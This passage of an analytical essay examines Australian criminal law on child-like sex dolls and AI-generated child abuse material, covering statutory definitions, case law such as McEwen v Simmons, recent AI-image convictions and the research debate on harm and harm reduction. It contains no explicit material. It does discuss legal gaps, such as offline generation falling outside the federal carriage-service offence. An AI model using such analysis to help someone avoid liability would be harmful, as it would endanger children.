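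The wording of section 273A.1 does not clearly settle whether a doll that might pass for 17 or 20 is illegal. Read literally, it covers a doll that resembles any person who *is* under 18, and since some 17-year-olds look like adults, it would outlaw a great many adult dolls. Parliament can hardly have intended that. The sensible reading is that the doll itself must appear to be under 18, but no court in these cases had to choose between the two readings.

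The section also applies the reasonable person standard only to likely use. It does not specify whose impression decides the resemblance, whereas Queensland applies a reasonable adult standard to both questions. In practice, a federal jury has to judge the resemblance for itself and be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who think the doll could as easily represent a 19-year-old as a 17-year-old should acquit.

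For another group of offences, the same 2019 Act lists appearance, medical opinion and official records as evidence courts can use to determine a real person's age. It has no such list for dolls. Official records could not apply to a doll, which has no birth date, and an expert could testify only about what it looks like.

Single parts are even harder to assess because they have no face, height or overall proportions to consider. The Tasmanian trader's container held some parts that appeared to depict a child and others an adult, and Border Force investigators had to separate them. The judge recorded that the 26 pieces in the charge ranged in size from small to extra small. Because the trader pleaded guilty, the court did not test whether size alone can prove that a part resembles the body of someone under 18.

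## The legal test for an image, and how it applies to AI output

Jurors may be as unsure about the apparent age of a person in a picture as about a doll's, but the legal test is different. Section 473.1 of the Criminal Code defines child abuse material in seven paragraphs. Paragraph (g) covers dolls, and paragraphs (a) to (f) cover pictures, recordings and text. The Code has no separate definition for computer-generated material, so an AI-generated image is illegal under federal law only if it fits one of those six paragraphs.

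### Paragraphs (a) to (f)

The paragraphs cover three kinds of subject matter, each as either a depiction, such as a photograph or drawing, or a description in words.

| Paragraph | Form | Subject matter | Age of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Depiction | A victim of torture, cruelty or physical abuse | Is, or appears to be, under 18 |
| (b) | Description | A victim of torture, cruelty or physical abuse | Is, or is implied to be, under 18 |
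| (c) | Depiction | A sexual pose or activity, or being present during one | Is, or appears to be, under 18 |
| (d) | Depiction | Listed private parts of the body, shown for a sexual purpose | Is, or appears to be, under 18 |
| (e) | Description | A sexual pose or activity, or being present during one | Is, or is implied to be, under 18 |
| (f) | Description | Listed private parts of the body | Is, or is implied to be, under 18 |

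All six paragraphs also include the offensiveness test.

Paragraph (c) fits most AI images of concern. It covers a picture of "a person, or a representation of a person" if the figure "is" or "appears to be" under 18 and takes part, or appears to take part, in a sexual pose or activity. Because of the word "appears", prosecutors do not have to prove that a real child exists or that any act took place. Because of the word "is", the paragraph also covers a sexual picture of a real 17-year-old who looks 25. A wholly synthetic image shows nobody with a true age, so paragraph (c) can cover it only if the figure appears to be under 18.

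Paragraph (d) is the only one of the six that mentions purpose. The depiction must be for a sexual purpose and must be the material's "dominant characteristic", which excludes family snapshots and medical photographs. Of the image rules, this is the closest to the likely-use test for dolls. Paragraph (c) has no purpose requirement, so a person who generates a picture as a joke or a provocation can still commit an offence.

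The paragraphs on descriptions matter for AI because chatbots produce text. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Is it a Crime to Produce, Possess or Distribute AI Generated Child* says that federal, state and territory definitions all cover written descriptions, and warns that storylines generated with a chatbot could be illegal. The same reasoning could apply to a detailed prompt that a user types into an image program, whatever the program produces.

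### "A representation of a person" and the Simpsons case

Paragraphs (c) to (f) come from the definition of "child pornography material" that Parliament repealed in 2019. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases* quotes the 2008 federal definition, whose main paragraph matches the current paragraph (c) almost word for word. Courts therefore judge an AI image made in 2026 by wording that Parliament passed in 2004, and rulings on the old definition still help to interpret the new one.

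The most important of those rulings is *McEwen v Simmons*. In February 2008 a Sydney magistrate convicted Alan McEwen of possessing child pornography under New South Wales law and of using his computer to access it under the federal Code. The material was sexual cartoons of characters from *The Simpsons*, including the family's three children. The magistrate fined him $2,000 for the federal offence and $1,000 for the state one, and placed him on a two-year good behaviour bond.

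McEwen appealed to the state's Supreme Court, where his lawyers argued that the figures departed so plainly and deliberately from the human form that they could not be "persons". Both statutes defined a person as a natural person, with little further guidance.

Justice Michael Adams dismissed the appeal. He drew on a Western Australian case, *Holland v The Queen*, about a man convicted under the Customs Act of importing a novel. The chief justice there had held that "person" in everyday speech covers "real, imaginary and fictitious persons". Adams saw differences between novels and pictures but accepted that the word could include invented characters. He also noted that the offences covered depictions of persons, and that the federal Code went further by including a "representation of a person". In his view, legislators wanted to deter both pictures of real children and other material, including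 cartoons, that could fuel demand for the abuse of children.

Adams also said that whether a drawing depicts a person is "a question of fact and degree", and that an animal with human traits remains an animal if that is the fair way to see it. He thought a stick figure could not depict a person, though it might depict a *representation* of one. The federal wording is therefore probably wider than the state wording he applied alongside it.

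A realistic AI image is an easier case than a cartoon with yellow skin and four fingers. If the cartoon is close enough to a human being, so is a figure that viewers could mistake for a photographed person. Adams did not have to consider AI images, but his reasoning depended on what the image showed, not how it was made. Sydney Criminal Lawyers reaches the same conclusion about AI imagery.

*McEwen* is still the decision of a single judge in one state, and judges elsewhere have been more careful about reading "person" broadly. In a 2014 District Court decision published by Queensland Judgments, the judge found it unsurprising that another court had ruled that "person" included a fictitious person. The definition in that case was so broad that it covered material advocating sexual activity with minors, which he noted Queensland's definition did not. This is a sensible objection to borrowing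 rulings on different statutes, but it applies much less to the federal definition, because "representation of a person" covers invented figures without stretching the word "person".

Queensland's law now appears to cover AI images too. In *AI Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Material Laws*, a law firm's overview, Mustafa (2026) interprets the state's definition as covering a generated figure who merely appears to be a child, even if the material does not depict a real event.

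### Apparent age and implied age

In *McEwen*, Adams considered both the ages implied by the television series and how old the characters looked in the drawings alone. The series implied that the boy was about ten and the older girl about eight. Adams found it difficult to give the drawn figures exact ages, but thought that the girl looked pre-pubertal and that the boy looked under 18 and possibly under 16, then the limit for the state offence.

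Section 473.1 now separates those two approaches. A depiction is judged by how old the person appears to be, and a description by how old the text implies they are. The difference matters when a caption doesn't match the picture. Suppose an AI program produces a sexual image of a woman who looks about 25, and someone adds a caption giving her age as 15. The figure does not appear to be under 18, so the picture alone is probably outside paragraph (c), although the caption could count as a description under paragraph (e). Conversely, a note stating that every character is an adult would not take a picture of a figure who plainly looks like a child outside paragraph (c).

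New South Wales separates the two approaches less sharply. According to Mustafa, its definition applies to a person who "is, appears to be, or is implied to be" a child, whatever form the material takes.

A recent prosecution in that state tested how far "implied" goes. A Sydney author wrote a novel about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. Although the character's stated age made her an adult, a court found the author guilty of three child abuse material charges on 10 February, according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026).

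The magistrate, Bree Chisholm, focused on the effect of the writing. She found that the book left readers with a mental picture of a man engaging in sexual activity with a young child, Bolza reported in *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction*. The author had sent the book to 21 advance readers, and police found 16 printed copies at her home. Those facts supported the charges of disseminating and possessing the material, in addition to the charge of producing it.

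In April the court gave the author an 18-month community corrections order, a supervised sentence served outside prison, and her conviction put her on the child protection register for eight years. Her barrister said she had set out to write an erotic book and had made a mistake. She appealed against both conviction and sentence, and the case was due before Parramatta District Court in June 2026, according to Bolza in *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*.

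The magistrate's reading is open to doubt. A book that repeatedly states or shows that a character is 18 implies that she is an adult who is pretending, and the statute covers people implied to *be* children. But an author could easily evade the law if one sentence about a character's age outweighed hundreds of pages describing a child. A magistrate's decision does not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how prosecutors use the word "implied" than of its settled legal meaning.

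For AI images, the ruling is mainly a warning against relying on labels. An image program's settings, a file name or an age stated in the prompt cannot settle how old the figure in the finished picture looks. Jurors have to decide that themselves, and they have even less to go on with a wholly synthetic figure than with a doll, which they can at least measure.

### The offensiveness test

The offensiveness test excludes material that would otherwise meet the definition but that reasonable people would accept in its context. In New South Wales, according to Go To Court Lawyers' *Child abuse material offences NSW*, courts consider four matters:

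- the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept
- any literary, artistic or educational merit
- any journalistic merit
- the general character of the material

The federal Code has a similar list, which includes medical, legal and scientific character but not journalism. The test could protect an illustration in a medical textbook or a serious graphic novel about surviving abuse. It would protect an AI-generated illustration on the same basis, since none of the factors concerns the tool used to make the picture.

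The test gives little protection to humour. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' account of *McEwen*, the cartoons were meant to shock and amuse, not to arouse, but the conviction stood. This was probably because the drawings, as the judge described them, showed sexual acts by figures with human anatomy. A realistic AI image of the same subject would be harder to defend as a joke.

The likely-use test for dolls protects ordinary objects. Pictures are harder to sort by use, because the same picture can be evidence in court, a textbook illustration and someone's private pornography, and nothing in it would show which. Parliament therefore needed a test based on all the circumstances, and that test gives judges and juries more discretion than the doll test does.

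Defendants are also most likely to contest a case about a purely synthetic image on this point. A defendant could accept that a figure looks 15 and still argue that the picture has artistic merit. Nobody made that argument in the Australian AI convictions described below, because each defendant pleaded guilty.

### Convictions over AI-generated images

Three Australian convictions involve AI-generated images, but no court in those cases ruled on a collection made up only of wholly synthetic images.

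The Launceston case of March 2024 began in November 2022, when police received reports that a user in Australia was saving and downloading illegal material. The reports came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects tips from technology companies. Police searched the home of a 48-year-old man the following May, and he pleaded guilty to one offence under section 474.22A and one under section 474.22. He received a two-year sentence and became eligible for parole after ten months. The AFP does not separate the AI-generated files on his computer from the rest, so the sentence is not a guide to the penalty for possessing AI images alone.

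The AI images were more central to the Melbourne case of July 2024, because the state charge was for producing them. But AFP reports that the man also took part in sexualised conversations about children and transmitted illegal material, and the 13-month sentence covered both offences. Some of his 793 images may have been altered images of real children.

The third case, also from Tasmania, is the most useful because it reached an appeal court. Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmanian court warns AI-generated child abuse material creates 'special need'* reports that police found 212 images and six videos on the laptop of a man named Hammer in December 2023. Some of the images were anime and others were AI-generated, while the videos showed real abuse. He pleaded guilty to possessing material obtained through a carriage service, and in May 2025 a court sentenced him to two years in prison, with release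 on a $2,000 bond after 12 months.

Hammer appealed, arguing that the sentence was far too heavy, but the Court of Criminal Appeal dismissed the appeal on 23 April 2026. The judges heard that nobody could tell whether pictures of real children had been used to make the AI-generated ones. Justice Michael Brett, with whom the other two judges agreed, treated that uncertainty as a reason for severity. He said that the difficulty of finding out, together with a "virtually unlimited capacity" to generate such material, created "a special need for general deterrence", which means setting a sentence partly to discourage other people.

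Brett also said that such material causes significant harm even when no real child is involved. This supports punishing the possession of wholly synthetic images, but the court did not need it to decide the appeal, because Hammer also had videos of real children. The court was reviewing a sentence after a guilty plea, so it did not have to rule on whether an image of an invented child meets the definition.

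The presence of a real child can matter at sentencing even though it is irrelevant to guilt. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Commonwealth child sex offences*, a guide for judges last reviewed in February 2026, a court sentencing a federal offender must consider any harm to victims, along with the maximum penalty and any minimum. A court could therefore give a lighter sentence for a collection known to be wholly synthetic. Brett's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, at least where nobody can tell whether the images show a real child.

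Other cases may bring clearer answers. In August 2025 Border Force officers searched a traveller's baggage and allegedly found illegal material on his phone. The Australian Federal Police's *NSW man charged with allegedly producing AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) says that the traveller, 58, faces three child abuse material charges and allegedly possessed more than 1,000 images and videos. In late July 2026, Queensland police charged a Gold Coast teacher who had allegedly used AI software on a work laptop to make explicit images of students and staff. If the allegations are true, the images of students are altered images of real people, so that case would also leave open the question of purely synthetic images.

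Australia's ban on wholly synthetic images has clear statutory support. The words "representation of a person" cover an invented figure, the court in *McEwen* applied them to a cartoon, and three defendants with legal advice pleaded guilty. However, no court in these cases had to test the ban in a contested trial.

### Dolls and images compared

The table compares the offence of possessing a doll with the federal offence of possessing image data. Both carry the same maximum penalty but differ in most other respects.

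| | Child-like sex doll (section 273A.1) | Image held as data (section 474.22A) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a real child be involved? | No | No |
| Apparent age | Resembles a person who is, or appears to be, under 18 | Depicts a person, or a representation of one, who is or appears to be under 18 |
| Purpose | Likely to be intended for simulated intercourse | Relevant only under paragraph (d), which requires a sexual purpose |
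| Offensiveness | No test | Reasonable persons must find the material offensive in all the circumstances |
| Link to a carriage service | None | Required, but presumed unless the accused disproves it |
| Defences | Police and security duties, law enforcement, the courts, approved research | Much the same list; artistic, educational or medical merit counts under the offensiveness test |
| Maximum penalty | 15 years | 15 years |

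The rows on real children and apparent age support the comparison between dolls and AI images, because Parliament banned both for what they look like, even when no real child exists. The rows on purpose and offensiveness show that the two bans protect innocent owners in different ways. The owner of a shop mannequin relies on the object's ordinary function, while the publisher of a medical drawing relies on its merit and character.

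If the doll rule replaced the image rule, almost every AI image would become legal, because a picture is not usually an object for simulating intercourse and so would fail the likely-use test. A legislature that wanted to copy Australia's treatment of images would have to copy paragraphs (a) to (f) but not paragraph (g).

### When no carriage service is involved

The offences differ most clearly in their link to a carriage service. Before 2019, federal law punished people for transmitting, accessing or soliciting child abuse material online, and for possessing it with the intention of dealing with it online. According to the Parliament of Australia, section 474.22A was meant to make possession itself a crime.

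Once prosecutors prove the rest of the offence, the court presumes the link to a carriage service. Absolute liability also applies to the link, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew about it, and an honest mistake about it is no excuse.

To rebut the presumption, a defendant must prove it is more likely than not that they did not use a carriage service. The Code calls this a legal burden, and it is much harder to meet than the evidential burden on an owner who relies on a defence to the doll offence.

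How the images were made can therefore affect a federal case. If a person generates images with an online service, the pictures reach them over the internet, and the presumption is correct. Mustafa notes that most image-generation tools run on cloud servers and that many people do not realise how broad the term "carriage service" is. A person who generates images on their own computer may have downloaded the program, but the offence concerns how they obtained the *material*, and the program is not the material. If they could prove where the images came from, section 474.22A would not apply. It would not apply to a printed picture either, because a print is not data.

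None of this would matter for a doll. Someone who built one at home from local materials would commit the federal offence as soon as the finished doll met the test.

State law covers the remaining images. Section 91H of the New South Wales Crimes Act, for example, applies without any link to telecommunications, and its definition of "produce" suits AI well because it includes altering an image. Queensland has separate offences of making and possessing child exploitation material, and police charged the Gold Coast teacher with both, along with misusing a restricted computer. According to Mustafa, the school's principal said the images did not appear to have been shared. If so, the case shows a state prosecuting someone for images he allegedly made and kept to himself.

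A person who makes illegal images offline can still be punished, but may face a lower maximum sentence. In New South Wales the maximum is ten years instead of 15. The defences also differ, since state law excuses people who possessed the material innocently or received it unsolicited. Neither defence would help someone who made the images deliberately.

Parliament could probably remove the difference. The government relied on the Convention on the Rights of the Child for the doll offence. If that treaty supports a nationwide ban on possessing a doll that depicts no real child, it should also support a similar ban on possessing an image. This is the only respect in which the doll offence is a better model for AI images than the existing image offence.

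### Why the 2024 deepfake Act covers only adults

Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 covers only sexual material showing a person who is, or appears to be, 18 or older, so it does not govern AI images of minors. The Act made it a federal crime to use a carriage service to transmit such material without that person's consent, whether the material is genuine or made with technology. The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven in aggravated cases, such as when the sender also made the material.

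Parliament limited the Act to adults because the older offences already covered minors and carried heavier penalties. The Code already reflected this division in 2019, when Parliament added a note below the definition of "private sexual material", the term then used for offences about intimate images of adults. The note referred readers to the child abuse material offences for anything showing a person who is or appears to be under 18.

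The two sets of offences also protect people for different reasons. Consent decides whether sending a sexual image of an adult is a crime under the 2024 Act, but a minor's consent is irrelevant to the child abuse material offences. An offence for minors that required proof of non-consent would therefore be weaker than the existing law. The adult offence also requires a real person who has not consented, so it does not cover a wholly synthetic figure.

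New South Wales divides its law in a similar way. Mustafa explains that the state's intimate image offences now cover creating or sharing digitally made pictures of a real, identifiable person, with a maximum of three years in prison. He reports that civil liberties advocates fear some of the wording could cover parody, satire or artistic comment about public figures. The offensiveness test partly addresses that concern for images of minors, since courts must consider artistic merit when applying it.

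The Gold Coast allegations show how much depends on the age of the person depicted. The images of students and staff were allegedly made on the same laptop with the same kind of software. Possessing the images of students would be a serious crime even if nobody else saw them, but the federal deepfake offence would apply to the images of staff only if someone transmitted them.

Some images fall close to the line between the two sets of offences. A sexual image of a real adult altered to look 14 is child abuse material because it depicts someone who appears to be under 18. A sexual image of a real 17-year-old is also child abuse material, however old the software makes her look, as long as it still depicts her. A sexual image of a wholly synthetic figure who looks 19 is covered by neither set, because it depicts no real person whose consent is needed or whose true age could make the image illegal.

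## Reasons for banning a doll: risk to children and moral wrong

The Australian government gave its reasons for the doll ban in a 2019 memorandum to Parliament. It took most of them from a review by Brown and Shelling that the Australian Institute of Criminology had published in March of that year. Brown and Shelling had developed their questions with the Department of Home Affairs, whose minister sponsored the bill. They asked whether child-like sex dolls promote the sexualisation of children, whether using one is a step up from viewing illegal images, whether it makes a contact offence (sexual abuse committed in person) more likely, and whether offenders could use dolls to groom children.

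The government first introduced the bill in February 2019, a month before the review came out, so ministers had already chosen a ban, although officials may have seen the findings in draft.

### The 2019 review and its four harms

Brown and Shelling searched six academic databases, along with reports, magazines and newspapers. They found almost no studies that tested the effects of using any sex doll, adult or child-like, and called the evidence "very weak". They therefore inferred most of their conclusions about child-like dolls from research on people who view illegal images and from essays about sex dolls.

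The review suggested four kinds of harm: escalation, desensitisation, the treatment of children as sexual objects and products, and grooming. Escalation means that a person might move from viewing images to using a doll, and then to abusing a child. Brown and Shelling cited a study of 136 online offenders in Australia, which found that those who viewed only photographs were less likely to prefer extreme material than those who watched videos. They combined this finding with research suggesting that people prefer physical things to virtual ones. They also reported contrary evidence that, in official records, typically fewer than seven per cent of image offenders go on to commit a contact offence, although offenders' own accounts suggest the true figure could be much higher.

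The desensitisation argument is that because a doll shows no pain or fear, its owner might lose sight of what abuse does to a child. The argument about objects and products is that a buyer who chooses a doll's features treats children as merchandise, and that each order shows manufacturers there is a market. On grooming, Brown and Shelling cited a New South Wales case in which an offender used an adult sex doll with a minor, but they found no evidence that anyone had used a child-like doll that way.

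They described escalation as "currently unproven" and found no evidence that dolls prevent abuse, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that using a doll could make abuse more likely by making the user less sensitive to its harm. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, objected that the Institute had promoted one side of the debate and played down the other without evidence for either. The criticism is fair, and appealing to caution doesn't resolve it, because if dolls did divert some people from abuse, a ban would also harm children.

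### From "possible" to "likelihood"

At the start of the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the government reported the review fairly, writing that escalation was "possible" and that dolls "could" help an offender groom a child, though it left out the word "unproven". In the human rights statement later in the document, it cited only the same review but referred to "the likelihood" that dolls increase the risk to real children. To defend the intrusion into people's homes, it wrote that using a doll "increases the chance" that an offender will abuse a child.

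It also wrote that doll use often supports "an industry that profits from, and perpetrates, the abuse of children". Brown and Shelling had said that making a doll does not directly harm a child.

The human rights statement had to show that the offence was necessary and proportionate. A possible risk might be enough, but the government would then have had to argue how much risk justifies a prison term of up to 15 years. It avoided this question by treating the risk as established. In 2021 the Australian Federal Police similarly presented an untested possibility as a research finding when it told the public that the Institute "has found" that using dolls may lead to escalation.

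The same statement gives different reasons for the two possession offences. For images, the government wrote that the offence was necessary because the material abuses its subject, "being an actual child". This reason does not apply to wholly synthetic images, which have no actual child as their subject, although the legal definition covers them.

When the government wrote the image rule in 2004, it gave a reason for covering invented figures. According to Brown and Shelling, the memorandum to that year's bill said that cartoons and animation could "fuel further demand for similar material", and that meeting this demand could lead to more abuse. Brown and Shelling then extended the argument to dolls, reasoning that if computer-generated images could cause indirect harm, so could dolls. Citing the doll ban as evidence that synthetic images are dangerous is therefore partly circular.

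### Applying the four harms to synthetic images

The escalation argument is weaker for an image than for a doll. Brown and Shelling thought a doll went further than an image because it is physical and lets the user act out abuse. They cited the legal philosopher Litska Strikwerda, who argued that the step from a child-like doll to abuse may be smaller than the step from watching abuse material. If she is right, a wholly AI-generated image is further from a contact offence than a doll is, and a legislature would need separate evidence that viewing such images leads to contact offences.

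The desensitisation argument applies about equally to dolls and AI-generated images. An invented figure in a picture suffers nothing, and the picture need not show truthfully what abuse does to a child. The argument about treating children as objects also applies to images, but the part about treating them as products depends on how the image was made. Someone who pays a website for images signals demand to a seller much as a doll buyer does, but there may be no seller when someone generates images on their own computer.

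The grooming argument is stronger for images than for dolls. Brown and Shelling cited research showing that offenders already use abuse material to make sexual contact seem normal to a child, but for child-like dolls they had only an analogy with adult dolls. A child who sees a realistic picture may not be able to tell that software made it.

Collective Shout makes no such distinctions. It says that access to dolls and to virtual or AI-made material encourages abuse. No published study supports that claim about synthetic images in general.

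### A survey of doll owners

Harper and Lievesley, psychologists at Nottingham Trent University, ran what they believed to be the first study of people who own child-like dolls. They advertised an anonymous online survey on forums for doll owners and on two international forums for people sexually attracted to children. Their sample had 85 men who owned at least one child-like doll and 120 who were attracted to children but owned no doll.

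Participants read five hypothetical abuse scenarios and rated their reactions from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant more interest. Only 79 people completed this part, 38 of them doll owners. The survey also asked about past offences.

| Measure | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Overall interest in the scenarios | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| Expected arousal | 2.61 | 3.94 |
| Intention to act that way | 1.42 | 2.05 |
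| Expected enjoyment | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| Had sexual contact with someone under 16 since turning 18 | 15 of 74 | 16 of 102 |
| Had obtained or viewed sexual images of children | 36 of 74 | 63 of 101 |

Owners scored lower on all four ratings, although the difference in expected enjoyment was just short of statistical significance. Their reported offending did not differ significantly from that of non-owners. When the researchers adjusted for age, personality and other factors together, the result for enjoyment reversed, and owners expected to enjoy abuse more than non-owners did. Owners also reported more behaviour that treats others as sexual objects.

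The reversal deserves little weight, though either side could quote this study selectively. The model used 20 factors to separate two groups, and at most 79 people had answered the questions on all of them. Estimates from so few people are imprecise, so the model's findings in the owners' favour are no more reliable than the reversal. The simple comparisons are more reliable, but they are based on only 38 owners.

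The figures on past offending don't settle the matter either. About 20 per cent of owners and 16 per cent of non-owners admitted sexual contact with a child. The groups are so small that a rough calculation puts the difference anywhere between owners being 7 percentage points less likely to have offended and 16 points more likely.

Harper and Lievesley found no clear evidence that dolls raise or lower the risk of abuse. They listed several reasons for caution. People chose whether to take part, and owners had a motive to make dolls look harmless while legislators were considering bans. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether a difference arose before or after someone bought a doll. The abuse scale has no proven link with actual offending. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a child-like doll.

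The study also includes no doll owners from Australia or New Zealand, so it has no data on people who own dolls under the Australian ban. It lacks a comparison group with no sexual interest in children, so it compares owners only with other people who may already be at higher risk.

In March 2026, NTU summarised the study for a general audience in *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?* The summary repeats that the evidence favours neither side, but suggests that policy should consider the dolls' potential role in reducing harm, particularly because 79.2 per cent of the non-owners were interested in having one. Interest in owning a doll is no evidence that a doll would stop anyone from abusing a child, and when the 85 owners could write in other reasons for having one, only one mentioned preventing an offence.

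### Cases from courts and newspapers

Two Australian studies looked at people police had already caught. One of them, *Sexual offending with child-like sex dolls in Australia* (Richards, Miles and Elias, 2025), examined 14 court cases. Most offenders were men with no earlier convictions who had a diagnosis of paedophilic disorder or a deviant sexual interest. Police found other child abuse material in most cases. Some offenders had altered their dolls using photographs of real children, and some had committed contact abuse.

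The researchers concluded that most of these men were already committing image offences. This fits the idea that people move from images to dolls, but it doesn't show that the doll led to anything further.

Richards, Elias and Miles (2026) studied 33 Australian cases reported in the press. They found that people caught with dolls more closely resembled people who commit image offences than people who abuse children in person, and tended to specialise in this type of crime. If this pattern is general, it gives Parliament a reason to treat dolls and images as one legal category, but it does not support the view that doll owners will go on to abuse children in person.

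Both samples consist of people police had already searched, usually after customs stopped a parcel. Police are more likely to lay charges when they find illegal images, and those cases are then more likely to reach court and the newspapers. The data leave out buyers whose dolls got through customs and people whose homes contained nothing else of interest.

Chatterjee reports in *Child sex dolls and robots* that British border officers intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year and that prosecutors charged seven people with importing them. Six of the seven also faced allegations about illegal images. That proportion is striking, but it isn't evidence about the people who ordered the other dolls. Neither is the Forbes case, in which a seized parcel led police to an abduction plan.

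The Australian studies use court and press samples, which are likely to overstate how often owners commit other offences, because those offences are often what brought the owners to notice. The English survey relied on volunteers and may understate it. A better study would follow buyers from the time of purchase and compare them with similar people who did not buy a doll. Harper and Lievesley proposed something close to this, but admitted that it would be hard to do where buying a doll is a crime.

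### What research on image offenders adds

Researchers know more about people who view illegal images than about people who own dolls. The Institute's August 2026 review, *Pathways to onset of contact child sexual abuse* (Wolbers, Wrightson-Hester et al. 2026), covered 23 studies of what precedes a person's first contact offence. It identified 15 factors, including childhood abuse, stress, access to children and the use of abuse material, but not dolls.

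Two of the studies examined whether image offences lead to contact offences, with differing results. One followed 255 image offenders over 20 years and found that only ten (four per cent) had a later contact offence on record. In the other, some offenders told interviewers that repeated exposure to abuse material had distorted their thinking and reduced their guilt before they first abused a child.

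Both findings can be true. Police records miss most undetected abuse, so four per cent is a minimum. The interviews were with people who had gone on to offend, so they can show that some viewers progress to abuse but not how many do. Neither finding gives much support to the claim that possessing an image makes later abuse likely.

The evidence on wholly synthetic images is even more indirect. The 20-year study appeared in 2022, so most of its material must predate software that can generate realistic pictures. Harper and Lievesley asked about sexual images of children without separating photographs from invented figures. People who deliberately look for images with no real victim might differ from the people in these studies, or they might collect images of real children as well. The collections in the Tasmanian AI cases contained both, but those cases also came to light through police investigations.

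### The harm-reduction argument

Some researchers argue that dolls might protect children. Some people are sexually attracted only to children and can never lawfully act on it, and attraction alone does not mean that a person will offend. A doll or an invented picture would give them an outlet that involves no victim, and might reduce the temptation to seek out a real child or real abuse material. Brown and Shelling describe a proposal to supply dolls through psychiatrists, which Moen and Sterri made in a book chapter on computer-generated images. The defence of dolls has therefore also drawn on the debate about images.

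*Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024), a review from a German institute of forensic psychiatry, gives the fullest account of the evidence. In one online survey, doll users attracted to children said they had watched less pornography and behaved less compulsively since they began using dolls. In interviews about doll bans, mostly with people affected by Germany's 2021 law, only a few said they had given up their dolls. A minority said losing this outlet had raised their risk of offending against children.

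These are the users' own accounts, and users have an interest in keeping their dolls. The interviews are still relevant to a legislature because they suggest that some owners ignore a ban, but they don't show that a ban led anyone to commit an offence.

Desbuleux and Fuss also cite research finding that sexual violence fell in some Western countries as ordinary pornography became easier to get, and that reported child abuse fell in the Czech Republic after pornography became legal. This is the closest their review comes to evidence on whether images can substitute for offending. However, Czech legalisation coincided with the end of communist rule, when much else was changing, and a national trend cannot show how individual viewers behaved. Desbuleux and Fuss acknowledge that other researchers interpret the pornography findings differently.

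The dispute continued in *Child Abuse & Neglect* in 2025 and 2026. Cuvalo and Wekerle (2025), in *Child sex doll and sex robot research*, started from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the treaty behind Australia's doll offence. They argued that children's safety must come before the developmental concerns of adults, and found "very little supportive scientific evidence" for harm reduction. They noted that some treatment settings had used dolls with adults who sought help, and called for a uniform approach in policy and clinical practice.

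Salter (2025), in *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention*, supported them and criticised how other researchers recruit. He argued that surveys of forums for people attracted to children present the forums' political aims as neutral findings. He did not name Harper and Lievesley's survey, but the criticism applies to it and is a good reason to distrust what its participants claim about themselves. It does not make the opposite claim true, and studying only convicted people has the selection problem already described.

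Salter makes a similar mistake himself when he writes that most buyers already possess other abuse material. His source is the study of 14 court cases, which can't show what most buyers have.

He does not rule out sexual images of invented children for every purpose. He accepts that recent Australian legislation letting police create AI-generated abuse material in approved undercover operations may be justified, because it can help officers rescue children. He also says the debate about dolls would be different if there were robust evidence that they prevent abuse. Part of his case therefore depends on evidence, but his objection that a just society would not license such objects would remain whatever the evidence showed.

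Sarah Brown (2026) responded to both papers in a two-page commentary, *Child sexual abuse doll debate*. She is not the Brown who co-wrote the Institute's review.

The harm-reduction argument applies to synthetic images at least as well as to dolls, since images cost far less and don't require an overseas manufacturer. But a medical scheme would be harder to run with images, because a patient could copy one and pass it on, whereas a psychiatrist could lend a patient a doll and ask for it back. The burden of proof is the same for both, and neither Brown and Shelling nor Desbuleux and Fuss found a study showing that access reduces abuse.

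### Moral arguments that need no proof of risk

A legislature might decide that child-like dolls are wrong in themselves, whether or not they make anyone more dangerous. The government hints at this view in its memorandum, which lists protecting "public morals" as an aim of both the doll offence and the image offence, alongside public order and the rights of children. The memorandum does not explain what the moral wrong is, but philosophers and legal scholars have tried to.

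Danaher (2017), in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, considers robots that people might use to act out these crimes. He argues that the law may properly punish such use if two premises are true. The first, known as legal moralism, is that criminal law may sometimes punish a moral wrong that harms nobody else. The second is that acting out rape or child abuse with a robot is such a wrong.

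Danaher relies on two philosophers to support the first premise instead of defending it himself. Steven Wall argues that the law may sometimes stop people from damaging their own moral character, and Antony Duff understands crimes as wrongs that concern the whole public. According to Brown and Shelling, Danaher supports the second premise by arguing that such an act harms the user's character and shows indifference to what sex with a child-like figure means to others. He calls the argument tentative and says that his framework might also lead readers to question the reasons for a ban.

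His argument is about what a person does with a doll, so it supports the Australian offence of possession only if owning a doll is a fair proxy for using it. The likely-use test helps by limiting the ban to objects made for that purpose, but the ban still covers the Tasmanian trader who sold doll parts and had no sexual interest in children. If moral character is the test, the trader's wrong was making money from other people's use.

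The same argument fits some conduct with synthetic images better than other conduct. Writing a prompt for a sexual image of a child is closer to acting it out than viewing a picture is, because the writer chooses what to depict. Making an image as a joke, which the Australian definition also covers, is further from acting it out. The argument also does not depend on realism. If the wrong is taking sexual pleasure in an imagined child, the same objection applies to a crude drawing or a private story, and perhaps to a fantasy that nobody writes down. A legislature would need to limit Danaher's second premise before applying it to images.

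According to Brown and Shelling, Strikwerda argues on moral grounds that sex with a child-like doll lacks the equality and reciprocity that sexual relationships should have, and so erodes respect for other people. No adult sex doll can reciprocate either, but a defender of her view could reply that an adult doll represents someone who could be an equal partner, while a child-like doll represents someone who could not. On that reading, the objection also applies to a synthetic image that presents a child as a sexual partner. It is weaker against the viewer, who does not interact with the figure.

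According to Desbuleux and Fuss, she would ban child-like dolls and robots on moral grounds unless evidence shows that they protect real children. Desbuleux and Fuss warn, however, that a ban hinders the research that could provide this evidence. Australia's exception for approved research reduces this problem but leaves a minister to decide which studies go ahead.

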